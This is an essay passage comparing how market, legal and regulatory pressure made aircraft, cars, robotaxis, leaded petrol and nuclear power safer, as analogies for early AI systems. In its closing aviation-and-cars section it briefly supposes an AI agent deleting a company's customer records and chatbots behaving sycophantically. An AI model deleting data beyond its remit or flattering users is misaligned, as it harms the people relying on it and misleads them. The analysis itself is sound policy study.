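Paul Scharre, a former American soldier who studies military technology, argues in *Army of None* (2018) that bans succeed when a weapon seems horrible and of little military value, and when few countries need to cooperate. Campaigners against landmines understood that military value mattered. In 1996 the International Committee of the Red Cross concluded in *Anti-personnel Landmines: Friend or Foe?*, a study of past wars, that the mines had done armies little good, and dozens of military officers endorsed the study. The historian Bret Devereaux argued similarly in *Why Don't We Use Chemical Weapons Anymore?* (2020) that modern armies gave up poison gas mainly because high explosives and fast movement work better for them, while weaker armies that fight in a more static way still sometimes use it.

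Critics reply that a weapon's usefulness depends partly on whether it is stigmatised. In *The Chemical Weapons Taboo* (1997), the political scientist Richard Price pointed out that many new weapons disappoint at first and that armies improve the ones they regard as legitimate. A weapon that officers are ashamed of gets less money and training, and then looks useless. Nina Tannenwald's *The Nuclear Taboo* (2007) covers a case that is harder for sceptics to explain, because no state has used nuclear weapons in war since 1945 despite their enormous power. Fear of retaliation explains part of that restraint, but not why the United States declined to use them against opponents without nuclear weapons, such as North Vietnam.

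Public disgust at the use of nuclear weapons may be weaker than Tannenwald's account implies. Sagan and Valentino, in *Revisiting Hiroshima in Iran* (2017), asked Americans to imagine a war in which a nuclear strike on an Iranian city would save 20,000 American soldiers. Around 60 per cent approved of the strike even when it would kill two million civilians. If restraint has held, officials and officers may be more responsible for it than voters.

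Norway also borders Russia but stayed in the landmine treaty, which is a reason not to dismiss stigma altogether. More than 150 members remain after the five departures, though most of them face no likely invasion. The evidence fits a modest version of the argument, in which stigma discourages governments from using a weapon but a frightened government will use it anyway.

Many armies are likely to accept that drawback to get autonomous weapons. A drone that can find its own target keeps flying when jamming cuts the link to its pilot, which happens constantly in Ukraine. Bans on autonomous weapons would also be harder to police than bans on mines. Anyone who digs up a mine can see what it is, but a software change could let a drone strike without a person's approval and leave no visible mark.

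## Aircraft, cars and driverless cars

Unlike most people hurt by weapons, nearly everyone who dies in an airline crash was a customer. Airlines should therefore face more pressure from customers to be safe than almost any other business, and flying has become extremely safe. Cars are also much safer than they used to be, and a driverless taxi service can't last long if people are afraid to ride in it. These industries offer some of the best historical support for the idea that early AI systems will have to behave well. But they face pressure from buyers, courts and regulators all at once, and buyers seem to have contributed less to safety than one might expect.

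### How safe flying became

Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra of MIT calculated the chance that a passenger boarding a commercial flight anywhere in the world would die in an accident. MIT News reports that, by this measure, passengers were about 39 times safer in 2018–22 than in 1968–77, and that the risk roughly halved every decade. In this table, the figures for the first period and the last two periods come from Fortune (2025), and the rest come from MIT News.

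| Period | Risk of death per boarding |
|---|---|
| 1968–77 | 1 in 350,000 |
| 1978–87 | 1 in 750,000 |
| 1988–97 | 1 in 1.3 million |
| 1998–2007 | 1 in 2.7 million |
| 2008–17 | 1 in 7.9 million |
| 2018–22 | 1 in 13.7 million |

The risk differs greatly between countries. Euronews (2024) reports that it was about 1 in 80 million in the two safer of the study's three groups of countries, which include the European Union, the United States, China, India and Brazil. Passengers in the third group want to survive just as much, so passengers' wishes alone can't explain the difference. Stricter regulators may explain some of it, but the safer countries also tend to have newer aircraft and better-equipped airports.

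### What passengers can see

If passengers had driven this improvement, some airlines would probably have advertised themselves as safer than their rivals and charged more, but airlines almost never do this. Savage, in *Competition on the Basis of Safety?*, notes that similar airlines in the same region usually have statistically indistinguishable safety records. Economic theory predicts that their safety would differ, because two firms can avoid a price war by offering different levels of quality.

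Savage's model starts from an airline's expected safety cost per flight:

ESC(S) = e(S) + (1 − S)·D

S is the chance that a flight avoids a crash, e(S) is what the airline spends on prevention, and D is what a crash costs it, including compensation, higher insurance premiums and lost business. Even an airline whose passengers ignored safety would spend on prevention until another dollar would save it less than a dollar in expected crash costs. Passengers who want more safety than that have to pay for it.

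Suppose, with invented numbers, that a crash costs the airline $200 million and society as a whole $1 billion. A precaution that prevents one crash in a million flights is worth $200 a flight to the airline and $1,000 a flight to society. If it costs $500 a flight, the airline will leave it out unless each of the 150 passengers pays $2 more. Most passengers would probably agree to that if they knew about the precaution and believed that it worked. Savage concludes that airlines expect passengers not to notice above-average safety, and therefore don't try to sell it.

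Airlines seem to lose little business after a crash, even though passengers can hardly miss one. Borenstein and Zimmerman (1988), in *Market Incentives for Safe Commercial Airline Operation*, compared American airlines' traffic after accidents with the traffic they would otherwise have expected. Airlines insure against most of the direct costs of a crash but can't insure against losing customers, so the threat of losing them might be what keeps airlines careful. Before 1978, when the government still controlled fares and routes, accidents had little or no effect on demand. After deregulation there were weak signs of an effect. Share prices fell by about 1 per cent on average after a crash, which was small compared with the cost to society. For an airline worth $500 million, 1 per cent is $5 million, or $50,000 for each death in a crash that kills 100 people.

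Investors seem to care who was to blame for a crash. Mitchell and Maloney (1989), in *Crisis in the Cockpit?*, found that an airline's share price fell significantly only after crashes that were its own fault, such as those caused by pilot error. Higher insurance premiums explained part of the fall, and they attributed the rest to damage to the airline's brand. Chalk (1987), in *Market Forces and Commercial Aircraft Safety*, found that when a fatal crash cast doubt on the structure of an aircraft, its manufacturer lost an average of $21.3 million in market value, more than lawsuits and regulation could explain. Scheraga and Ornstein, in *Market forces and airline safety*, accept that airline shares move a lot after accidents, but think this is because investors treat the shares as short-term investments, and that the losses give airlines no direct motive to be safer.

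An airline may lose little after a crash even if the threat of losing customers keeps its standards up. If every airline already meets a high standard, a single crash may be bad luck and a poor guide to the safety of the next flight, so passengers would be right to ignore it. But passengers may also lose track of which airline to avoid. After a ValuJet plane crashed in Florida in May 1996, killing 110 people, federal regulators shut the airline down for about three months and its reputation never recovered. The following year, it merged with a smaller airline, AirTran, and took its name.

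### Learning from crashes

Governments employ specialists to work out why aircraft crash, so passengers don't have to. Under the rules of the International Civil Aviation Organization, a United Nations agency, the sole purpose of an investigation is to prevent future accidents, not to assign blame. In the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) recovers the flight recorders, publishes its view of the cause and recommends changes. It can't impose those changes, which leaves it free to criticise the regulator that can. Lawyers in a lawsuit for damages may use the factual findings of the board's investigators as evidence, but not the board's own reports.

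The industry also collects reports of accidents that nearly happened. In December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Washington descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same approach instructions and narrowly missed the mountain. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning never reached TWA. This led the government to set up the Aviation Safety Reporting System in 1976. Pilots, controllers and mechanics send reports to the space agency NASA, which removes their names and shares the lessons with everyone. A pilot who reports an accidental breach of the rules within ten days can usually avoid a penalty. This protection does not cover crimes or actual accidents.

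This arrangement partly answers Ramakrishnan's objection that liability punishes companies for looking into dangers. It rewards the person who reports a mistake and still lets victims sue after a crash. Weak customer demand for safety may have made it easier to set up. Airlines that don't compete on safety lose no selling point by helping a rival avoid a crash, and they benefit if the crash would have frightened their own passengers. AI developers who hope to sell their agents as more trustworthy than a competitor's have more reason to keep what they learn to themselves.

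### Competition and the Boeing 737 MAX

Flying kept getting safer despite price competition. The risk per boarding continued to fall after American deregulation, which freed fares and routes but left safety rules in place. However, the history of the Boeing 737 MAX shows how competition can weaken enforcement of those rules.

In December 2010 Airbus launched the A320neo, a version of its short-haul jet with more efficient engines. The following July American Airlines, previously a loyal Boeing customer, ordered 260 Airbus jets. Boeing had been considering a new aircraft, but that would have taken years, so it decided to put larger engines on the 737, a design from the 1960s. These engines changed how the aircraft handled. To compensate, Boeing added MCAS, software that relied on a single sensor and could push the nose down without the pilots' command.

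Airlines wanted pilots of older 737s to be able to fly the new model without expensive simulator training. The House transportation committee (2020) found that Boeing had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if regulators required such training. Boeing therefore had a strong reason to present MCAS as a minor change, and left it out of the pilots' manuals. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had delegated much of the approval work for the aircraft to Boeing's own employees. In a 2021 settlement, Boeing admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the agency about MCAS.

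The airlines were well-informed business customers, the kind that CNAS expects to reward safe AI, but their demand for lower training costs made the aircraft more dangerous. They did not know how Boeing was keeping those costs low, and their passengers knew even less.

On 29 October 2018 a faulty sensor reading set off MCAS on a Lion Air flight in Indonesia, and 189 people died. That December the FAA estimated that, without a fix, the fleet might suffer 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. It nevertheless let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on new software. On 10 March 2019 a second MAX crashed in Ethiopia, killing 157 people. China grounded the aircraft the next day, and the United States followed two days later, after most other countries had acted.

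The American grounding lasted 20 months. The crisis cost Boeing around $20 billion, compared with a criminal fine of $243.6 million in the 2021 settlement. In the formula used earlier, losing the licence to operate was far more expensive than the fine. Airlines could not easily have punished Boeing as severely by switching to Airbus, because Airbus had already sold several years of production. Even this loss did not fix all of Boeing's problems. In January 2024 a panel blew off a MAX in flight after the plane had left Boeing's factory without four bolts, and the FAA then limited how many MAXs the company could build.

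### Whether car buyers wanted safety

Carmakers long believed that safety doesn't sell, and their favourite evidence was Ford's 1956 safety campaign. Ford advertised stronger door latches and a steering wheel less likely to crush the driver's chest, and offered seat belts and padded dashboards as extras. Chevrolet outsold Ford that year, and Ford soon went back to advertising style and power.

But Chevrolet had also outsold Ford in 1955. Between the two model years, Chevrolet's production fell by about 8 per cent and Ford's by about 3 per cent, so the campaign may have helped. Some buyers evidently wanted safety, since Ford reported strong demand for the optional equipment. But demand can influence manufacturers only if they believe it exists. The industry concluded that buyers did not want safety and offered them little of it for another decade.

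The lawyer Ralph Nader attacked that attitude in *Unsafe at Any Speed* (1965), which accused carmakers of neglecting known dangers. General Motors (GM) hired private detectives to look into his life, and its president had to apologise before a Senate committee in March 1966. The scandal made the book famous. In September 1966 President Johnson signed a law that let the federal government set safety standards for new cars and required manufacturers to tell owners about defects. No one in either house of Congress had voted against it. A federal study in 1972 found that the Chevrolet Corvair, Nader's best-known example, handled no worse than comparable cars.

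Courts did not lead the change either. In 1966 a federal appeals court ruled in *Evans v. General Motors* that a carmaker had no duty to design a car that protects people in a collision. In 1968, after the first federal standards had taken effect, another appeals court took the opposite view in *Larsen v. General Motors*, which many courts later followed.

People argued for years about whether those standards saved lives. American road deaths per 100 million miles fell from about 24 in 1921 to 5.5 in 1966 and 1.1 in 2019, a fall of roughly 3 per cent a year both before and after the law. In *The Effects of Automobile Safety Regulation* (1975), the economist Sam Peltzman projected the earlier trend forward and found that the standards had not reduced total deaths. He argued that drivers who felt safer drove less carefully, and that the extra pedestrian deaths offset the lives saved inside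 cars.

Later studies support a weaker version of his claim. Crandall and Graham (1984) found some offsetting behaviour, but too little to cancel the benefit. Cohen and Einav (2003) found that seat belt laws reduced deaths and found no significant evidence of riskier driving. In 2015 the federal road safety agency, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), estimated that vehicle safety technology had saved about 613,000 American lives between 1960 and 2012, more than half of them through seat belts. However, Winston, Maheshri and Mannering (2006) found that drivers in Washington State largely offset the benefits of airbags and antilock brakes. The steady trend before 1966 is also weaker evidence against the law than it looks, because deaths per mile had been rising in the few years before Congress acted.

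The evidence on market penalties for defects is mixed too. *The Impact of Product Recalls on the Wealth of Sellers* (Jarrell and Peltzman, 1985) found that a recall reduced a carmaker's share value by much more than the repairs cost, and hurt its competitors as well. Losses that large would be a strong incentive to avoid defects. But Hoffer, Pruitt and Reilly (1988) corrected errors in the car data and found little evidence of significant losses to shareholders.

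### When demand for safe cars appeared

Airbags show more clearly how demand developed. GM offered them in some large cars from 1974 to 1976 and had prepared to make 100,000 a year, but sold only about 10,000 altogether. In 1984 the government required carmakers to phase in automatic protection, either airbags or self-fastening belts. More people then saw airbags work, and Chrysler began to advertise them. In *Automobile Air Bags in the 1990s* (1995), Mannering and Winston studied American households' choices and concluded that buyers had come to value airbags enough to cover their cost. In their view, the market was working properly because demand grew as people learned about airbags, and the later law that made them compulsory was largely unnecessary.

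Even so, much of what buyers learned came from cars that manufacturers had equipped to satisfy a regulator. NHTSA also helped buyers compare cars by publishing the results of its own crash tests, starting in 1979, and turning them into simple star ratings in the 1990s. In the formula, a crash rating moves some of a manufacturer's safety effort into v, the part that customers can see.

European ratings had an immediate effect. The first tests by Euro NCAP, a programme backed by governments and consumer groups, gave the small Rover 100 one star in February 1997. Its sales collapsed, and Rover stopped making it before the end of the year. Carmakers had complained that no car could get four stars under such severe standards, but a Volvo did within months.

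The order of events therefore suggests that regulators did more than buyers to make cars safer. There was a little demand for safety in 1956, but it became a strong commercial force only after governments had required safety equipment and official bodies had made cars easy to compare. AI buyers are still closer to the position of car buyers in 1956, because developers' model cards are so hard to compare.

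Car buyers also continued to put their own safety ahead of other people's. Drivers who choose a large vehicle to protect their families put everyone else in more danger. Michelle White estimated in *The "Arms Race" on American Roads* (2004) that for every fatal crash that people in large vehicles avoid, at least 4.3 additional fatal crashes happen to others. A five-star rating for protecting occupants encourages such purchases unless the tests also measure the danger to people outside the car.

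### Cruise and the pedestrian in San Francisco

Passengers in driverless taxis and everyone else on the road depend on an AI system for their safety, so these taxis are a closer comparison for early AI than ordinary cars. GM's Cruise was one of the two leading American operators until October 2023.

On the night of 2 October, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The car braked but struck her and stopped. Its software had misjudged the collision, so the car then tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet at up to 7 miles an hour and causing severe injuries.

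Cruise told journalists about the other driver and its own car's hard braking, but not about the dragging. A law firm hired by Cruise later found that employees had tried to show regulators the full video. Poor internet connections often kept officials from seeing it properly, and nobody mentioned the dragging aloud. On 24 October California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended the company's driverless permits, saying that the cars were unsafe and that Cruise had misrepresented them. Two days later Cruise took its driverless cars off the road nationwide. Its chief executive resigned in November, and it dismissed about a quarter of its staff in December.

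Three authorities fined Cruise a total of about $2.1 million for its incomplete reports, and the company reportedly paid the woman between $8 million and $12 million. These sums were small compared with the more than $10 billion GM had invested in Cruise. Losing the permit did much more damage, because Cruise could no longer run the service. In December 2024 GM stopped funding its robotaxis, citing the time and money it would take to expand and growing competition. The accident probably hastened that decision, but Cruise had been losing billions and might have closed anyway.

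Through the permit system, regulators punished Cruise for dishonesty as well as danger, which is harder for courts and customers to do. Cruise might have kept its permit if it had described the whole accident on the first morning. A developer in that position gains from honesty only if it expects regulators to find out the truth, and here the car's cameras had recorded the accident.

### Waymo's crash record

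Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company, Alphabet, is now the leading American robotaxi operator. By the end of June 2026 its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. The company publishes these comparisons with human drivers in the cities where it operates:

| Crash outcome | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |
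| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Airbag opens in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |

Waymo counts its own crashes from the reports that federal law requires, regardless of who was at fault. The human rates come from police records of passenger vehicles in the same counties, adjusted to match the areas where Waymo drives most. The company also raises the human injury rate because an estimated 32 per cent of injury crashes are not reported to the police. Without this correction, the human rate would be about 2.6 injury crashes per million miles, and Waymo's would still be 74 per cent lower.

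The comparison group includes drunk and exhausted people and owners of old cars without modern safety features. Waymo says it can't calculate a local rate for sober drivers alone, because nobody knows how many miles they drive. A study led by the insurer Swiss Re, in collaboration with Waymo, partly avoids this problem by comparing Waymo with human drivers of recent cars. Over 25 million miles, Waymo had 90 per cent fewer claims for bodily injury than those drivers.

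Waymo produced most of this evidence itself, although it publishes the underlying data and several of its papers have passed peer review. Analysts caution that the cars drive only on city roads that Waymo has mapped in advance (Quartz, 2026). Waymo says it has too few miles to measure deaths separately. Its rate in the most serious category is based on about three crashes, compared with the 58 expected at the human rate. The large reduction is hard to dismiss, but it applies to the places and conditions in which Waymo has chosen to operate.

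The published rates also exclude freeways and any bad driving that doesn't end in a collision. Some of Waymo's worst problems of 2026 were in these two categories.

### Recalls that did not end the problem

In the autumn of 2025, schools in Austin, Texas, reported that Waymo cars were illegally passing school buses stopped with their lights flashing. KSAT's *Waymo recalls certain models after reports of vehicles not stopping* (2025) describes 19 incidents, including one in which a student had just crossed in front of the car and was still in the road. The district asked Waymo to stay off the roads while children were travelling to and from school. Waymo said that software updates completed by 17 November had made its cars better than human drivers at this task, and it issued a formal recall in December.

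On 9 November 2026 NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether that fix had worked. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* reports that most of the violations took place after Waymo said it had updated every car. Waymo replied that it had received no citations for school bus violations since March. Bus cameras record each violation, so people can act on such a fault before a child dies. But although detection and blame came quickly, the update still didn't stop the violations.

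Freeway construction zones followed a similar pattern.

- In June 2026 Waymo recalled 3,871 cars after at least 13 incidents in which they had driven into closed construction zones, according to Motor1's *Waymo Is Facing A Major Recall*. It kept them off freeways while it worked on a fix.
- In November California barred Waymo from its freeways over a series of such incidents, and the company then suspended freeway driving across the country.
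- On 19 November Waymo filed another recall over closed freeway lanes, for which it was still developing a remedy, and one over intersections where police officers direct traffic by hand. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reports that the freeway incidents had caused no collisions or injuries.

Waymo had also recalled 3,791 cars in May because they might slow down for a flooded road but not stop. Fox Business' *Waymo recalls massive autonomous fleet after incident flags major safety issue* explains that Waymo could update them all at once because it owned the whole fleet. It restricted driving in bad weather on 20 April, the same day an empty car drove into floodwater. No maker of ordinary cars could have responded that fast. In the most serious open case, a Waymo car struck a child near a school in Santa Monica in January.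 Waymo says the car braked from 17 to under 6 miles an hour before the impact, and that an attentive human driver would have hit the child harder. NHTSA and the NTSB are investigating.

The California ban is an impressive example of public control because officials acted before anyone was hurt, against a company with a much better overall crash record than human drivers have. They could do this because Waymo, unlike a chatbot, needs a permit.

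### Tesla and the Benavides verdict

Tesla sells its driver assistance software to private owners, who must keep watching the road. In April 2019 George McGee was driving a Model S with Tesla's Autopilot switched on in Key Largo, Florida, when he dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car went through an intersection at 62 miles an hour and hit a parked vehicle. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was standing beside the parked vehicle, and badly injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

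In August 2025 a federal jury found Tesla 33 per cent responsible for the crash. Jalopnik's *Tesla Must Pay $243 Million Judgement Over Fatal 2019 Autopilot Crash* divides the award into $42.6 million in compensation and $200 million in punitive damages. The plaintiffs argued that Tesla had misled drivers about what Autopilot could do, while Tesla blamed McGee alone. In 2026 the trial judge refused to overturn the verdict.

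The $243 million verdict against Tesla over a fatal crash is not yet final. On 9 November Tesla was still asking the appeals court to throw it out (Curley, 2026, *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict*). The US Chamber of Commerce and other business groups warned the court that the verdict could discourage innovation (Kang, 2026, *Tesla's $243M Crash Verdict Can't Stand, Biz Groups Say*).

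The award is large for a single crash but only about a quarter of one per cent of Tesla's 2025 revenue. Its main effect may be on other cases, since Tesla settled at least four more Autopilot lawsuits after the verdict. But the verdict came more than six years after the crash and depended on evidence that was nearly lost. The Washington Post reported that Tesla said it could not find key data from the crash, which a hacker working for the plaintiffs then recovered from the car's computer.

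A California regulator got a more specific change from Tesla by threatening to suspend its licence over its advertising. Tesla avoided the suspension by dropping terms that the state considered misleading, according to a Fox Business headline. The jury's award gave Tesla a reason to describe its software more carefully, but only the state could require this as a condition of doing business.

### What made these machines correctable

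A crash does its harm within seconds. Witnesses see it, and wreckage or recorded data usually connects it to one machine. The victims often include the customers and, in an airliner, the pilots, so the people who operate the machine share its risks. Crashes are also common enough, at least on the roads, for statisticians to measure whether a design change has helped.

When one of these conditions was missing, the pressure weakened even in these industries. Passengers could not see how MCAS worked, and the danger that large cars posed to people outside them did not fall on the buyers. Some harm from early AI systems resembles a crash. If an agent deletes a company's customer records, the company knows at once and can examine the logs. Sycophancy leaves no such obvious evidence, and its harm is more like the slow poisoning from leaded petrol. The record of aircraft and cars is therefore a better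 guide to accidents with agents than to sycophancy.

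## Leaded petrol, nuclear power and social media

Public pressure was poorly matched to the harm done by leaded petrol, nuclear power and social media. Lead from petrol damaged children for decades without any signs their parents could notice, whereas the public learns of an airliner crash within hours. Fear of nuclear power has closed reactors that were killing far fewer people than the coal plants that kept running. Social media companies earned more from features that people found hard to stop using, even though many users would have preferred a world without the apps.

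### Leaded petrol

In December 1921 researchers at General Motors found that a little tetraethyl lead stopped engine knock, the uneven burning of fuel that limits an engine's power. Other additives also worked, but according to Environmental History's *Ethyl lead gas history*, the researchers believed lead would make more money. Thomas Midgley, the engineer who led the work, calculated in 1923 that the company could capture a fifth of the petrol market and earn 3 cents a gallon, or about $36 million a year. In August 1924 General Motors and Standard Oil of New Jersey formed the Ethyl Corporation to sell the lead additive.

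That October, workers making the additive at Standard's Bayway refinery in New Jersey became violently delirious. Seven died, according to Kovarik's history of Ethyl in the *International Journal of Occupational and Environmental Health*, though *Tetraethyl Lead Fatal to Makers* (Bent, 1925), a newspaper report of the time, gives five. Bent also revealed that eight workers had died at a DuPont plant over 18 months and that 300 more had fallen ill. Four of those eight died in 1925, while officials were still investigating Bayway. Midgley said the additive "becomes dangerous due to carelessness of the men in handling it" (Cry Wolf Project, *Quote*).

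Public alarm at first led several cities and states to ban leaded petrol, and Ethyl to suspend sales in May 1925, shortly before a federal conference on the subject. Rosner and Markowitz, historians of the controversy, ask whether the industry had to prove the additive safe or health experts had to prove it dangerous. The companies argued that petrol contained too little lead to hurt the public, and that the deaths were therefore a matter of factory safety. Yandell Henderson, a physiologist at Yale, predicted that the poisoning would develop so gradually that nearly everyone would be using leaded petrol before the public noticed.

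The conference asked for an expert committee, which had about seven months to report. In January 1926 Howell, Chesley and colleagues (1926), in *Report of Committee of Seven Recognized Authorities*, found no good grounds for a ban after examining 252 men, mostly drivers and garage workers. They warned that wider use over a longer time might reveal dangers they had missed, and they asked for further publicly funded research. Ethyl resumed selling the additive, and within a few years nearly all American petrol contained it. In 1936 the Federal Trade Commission ordered a competitor to stop telling customers that Ethyl petrol was unsafe, which made it hard for a refiner to win business by leaving the lead out.

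The government did not pay for the research, so the industry did. Robert Kehoe, Ethyl's medical adviser, had prepared the company's summary of the hazards for the 1925 conference (*Progress Report of Tetraethyl Lead Committee*, 1925, contents list). For the next four decades his laboratory at the University of Cincinnati, which depended on money from the lead and car industries, produced much of the evidence on whether leaded petrol was safe. Kehoe found lead even in people with no special exposure, and concluded that it was natural and harmless below a fairly high level. But those people had been absorbing lead too, and in 1965 the geochemist Clair Patterson argued that ordinary Americans carried about 100 times the natural amount.

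A child can lose several IQ points to lead without looking ill. *Lead exposure and the 2010 achievement test scores of children* notes that symptoms such as stomach pain and clumsiness typically appear only at 60 micrograms per decilitre of blood or more. In 1979 Herbert Needleman and his colleagues measured lead in the teeth of children who seemed healthy, and found that those with more lead did worse on tests of intelligence and behaviour. By then almost all children in the United States had been exposed. According to *Environmental lead risk in the 21st century*, a survey between 1976 and 1980 found that 99.8 per cent of young children had more than 5 micrograms per decilitre. American health officials now intervene at 3.5.

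People noticed the refinery deaths and traced them to the additive, and the companies made their factories safer but did not change the fuel. Nobody noticed the damage to children, and a parent who had noticed could not have known whether the lead came from petrol, paint or pipes. Motorists got a smoother engine, but everyone breathed the lead, so even a well-informed driver gained almost nothing by being the only one to buy cleaner fuel.

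The first big push towards unleaded petrol in the United States came from concern about smog rather than lead poisoning. From 1975, carmakers needed catalytic converters to meet new smog limits, and lead ruins converters, so the government required petrol stations to sell unleaded fuel. The Environmental Protection Agency also began limiting lead on health grounds in 1973. Ethyl sued and eventually lost. The final ban on leaded petrol for road vehicles took effect in 1996, more than 70 years after the Bayway deaths.

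Many countries took longer, and 117 still used leaded petrol less than 20 years before its use in cars ended worldwide in 2021, according to Smithsonian magazine's *Leaded Gasoline Use in Vehicles Has Now Officially Ended Worldwide* (2021). Innospec, by then the main manufacturer of the lead additive, pleaded guilty in 2010 to bribing foreign officials to keep buying it. The head of the UN Environment Programme (UNEP) said that people working for the phase-out in some countries had received threats, according to Fuels & Lubes' *UNEP partnership announces end of lead use in gasoline*. Algeria, the last country to sell leaded petrol for cars, stopped in July 2021. Some small aircraft still burn leaded fuel.

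*Childhood Lead‐Exposure Prevention Through Predictive Mapping of At‐Risk Housing Nationwide* cites an estimate by McFarland and colleagues that childhood exposure to leaded petrol had lowered the IQ of Americans alive in 2015 by a total of about 824 million points, which is roughly two and a half points per person. UNEP's *Era of leaded petrol over* (2021) estimates that ending its use worldwide prevents more than 1.2 million premature deaths and saves $2.45 trillion each year. This estimate is much less certain, because it requires assumptions about heart disease and crime in countries with few measurements, and because UNEP had led the campaign against leaded petrol.

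There is better evidence that removing lead from petrol works quickly. Shanghai began phasing out leaded petrol in 1997, when 57.8 per cent of children tested had more than 10 micrograms of lead per decilitre of blood. *Important steps to improve translation from medical research to health policy* reports that the share fell to 25.7 per cent a year later and 5.8 per cent by 2006.

### Nuclear power

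Hannah Ritchie of Our World in Data, a research publication based in Oxford, compared energy sources by the deaths they cause from accidents and air pollution per terawatt-hour of electricity. A terawatt-hour is roughly what 150,000 people in the European Union use in a year.

| Source | Deaths per terawatt-hour |
|---|---|
| Coal | 24.6 |
| Oil | 18.4 |
| Gas | 2.8 |
| Hydropower | 1.3 |
| Wind | 0.04 |
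| Nuclear | 0.03 |
| Solar | 0.02 |

The nuclear figure includes about 430 deaths from the Chernobyl accident of 1986 and 2,300 from Fukushima in 2011. Nearly all the Fukushima deaths were from the stress of evacuation. Estimates of eventual cancer deaths from Chernobyl are much higher. The World Health Organization has suggested up to 9,000, which would raise the nuclear figure to about 0.12. A 2006 report for Green members of the European Parliament suggested as many as 60,000, which would raise it to about 0.64. Even then, gas would be four times as deadly as nuclear power and coal nearly 40 times.

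The worst accident at an American nuclear power plant happened in March 1979, when a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted. It released little radiation, and most studies have found no clear effect on anyone's health. Utilities ordered no new reactors for almost 30 years afterwards, but orders had already collapsed before the accident, so public fear of it did not start the industry's decline. Utilities ordered around 40 reactors in 1973 and only 13 from 1975 to 1978, when electricity demand was growing more slowly and borrowing had become expensive.

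Costs had also risen before the accident, though researchers disagree about how much of the later increase it caused. Charles Komanoff's *Power Plant Cost Escalation* (1981) found that the real construction cost of new American reactors rose 142 per cent between 1971 and 1978. *Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors* (Lovering, Yip and Nordhaus, 2016) also found a steep rise before 1979, but the reactors still under construction that year eventually cost nearly three times as much per kilowatt as those already finished. Some of that difference would probably have appeared without the accident, because the unfinished reactors were newer and costs were already climbing. Koomey, Hultman and Grubler (2017) objected that the 2016 study left out interest during construction, which adds a great deal to the cost when regulators order changes to a half-built plant and the work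 takes years longer.

Komanoff attributed much of the early increase to stricter safety rules, which regulators adopted as the number of reactors grew. If he was right, society was already pressing for safety before Three Mile Island, and the accident increased that pressure.

Local opposition could also stop a finished plant. At Shoreham, on Long Island, a utility spent more than $5 billion on a reactor, but county officials refused to take part in an evacuation plan, saying that people could not get off the island in time. The plant had no accident, but it never entered commercial service, and in 1989 the utility agreed to hand it over to New York State for one dollar.

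After Fukushima, Germany shut eight of its 17 reactors within months and closed the last three in April 2023. Japan had no reactors running for nearly two years from September 2013. Jarvis, Deschênes and Jha estimated in 2019 that the German closures were causing about 1,100 extra deaths a year, mostly because coal plants ran more and polluted the air. *Be Cautious with the Precautionary Principle* (Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi, 2019) estimated that higher electricity prices in Japan led people to heat their homes less, and that at least 1,280 people died as a result between 2011 and 2014. Both estimates depend on guesses about what would have happened otherwise, but pressure to avoid one danger can expose people to a larger one that frightens them less.

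### Why nuclear power frightens people more than coal

The psychologist Paul Slovic spent much of his career studying why the public and experts rank dangers differently. In one study, members of the League of Women Voters and college students each ranked 30 activities and technologies by risk. Both groups put nuclear power first, while a group of experts put it twentieth. The lay groups estimated that nuclear power caused fewer deaths in an ordinary year than anything else on the list, but they expected far more deaths in a disastrous year.

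In *Perception of Risk* (1987), Slovic explained most of the pattern by how much people dread a risk and how unknown it is. People dread a risk if it seems uncontrollable, potentially catastrophic, fatal, and unfair in whom it threatens. A risk is unknown if people can't observe it, it is new, or its effects come late. Nuclear reactors scored high on both. The more people dreaded a risk, the more strictly they wanted the government to regulate it, whereas experts' rankings mostly followed annual deaths.

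Slovic also argued that people treat some accidents as signals of worse to come. A train crash that kills many passengers may have little effect beyond the victims and their families, because people think they understand trains. An accident in an unfamiliar system suggests that its operators don't understand it either. On this view, Three Mile Island hurt the industry because of what people thought it revealed about other reactors.

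He did not conclude that the public was simply wrong. Deaths per terawatt-hour don't include the more than 150,000 people who left their homes around Fukushima, or give extra weight to risks that people never agreed to take. A small chance of losing the use of a region for decades may deserve more attention than its average death toll suggests. But it is hard to see how any reasonable weighting would favour coal over nuclear power, and some governments kept burning coal while they closed reactors.

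Acceptance pressure depends on how risky people think a technology is. It will therefore be strongest against AI systems that seem alien and potentially catastrophic, whatever their actual record, and weakest against familiar, pleasant ones such as sycophantic chatbots. Developers can respond to the pressure by reducing the danger or by making it feel more ordinary.

### A cap on liability

The public punished nuclear companies for small accidents, but American law protected them from the full cost of a large one. Private insurers would not cover a catastrophe, and manufacturers would not build reactors without insurance, so Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act in 1957. The act limited the industry's total liability for an accident to $560 million, most of which the government would pay.

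The industry now provides the money. Operators carry $500 million of insurance for each site, and after a larger accident every operator must contribute up to about $160 million for each of its reactors. Together that makes roughly $16 billion. Congress would decide how to handle anything beyond that. In 2024 it extended the arrangement to 2065. Japan's government estimated in 2016 that compensation and decontamination after Fukushima would cost about ¥13.5 trillion, then worth roughly $120 billion. The American fund would have covered less than a seventh of that.

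Removing the cap might change less than one would expect. Japan had no cap, but the owner of the Fukushima plant could not pay, and the government had to rescue it. The Congressional Budget Office estimated in 2008 that the American cap was worth only about $600,000 a year per reactor, less than 1 per cent of the cost of the electricity, because a catastrophe is unlikely. Unlike ordinary liability, the shared fund makes each operator pay for the others' accidents, which gives it a reason to care how they run their plants. The proposal for joint liability among AI developers is meant to have much the same effect.

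### The return of support

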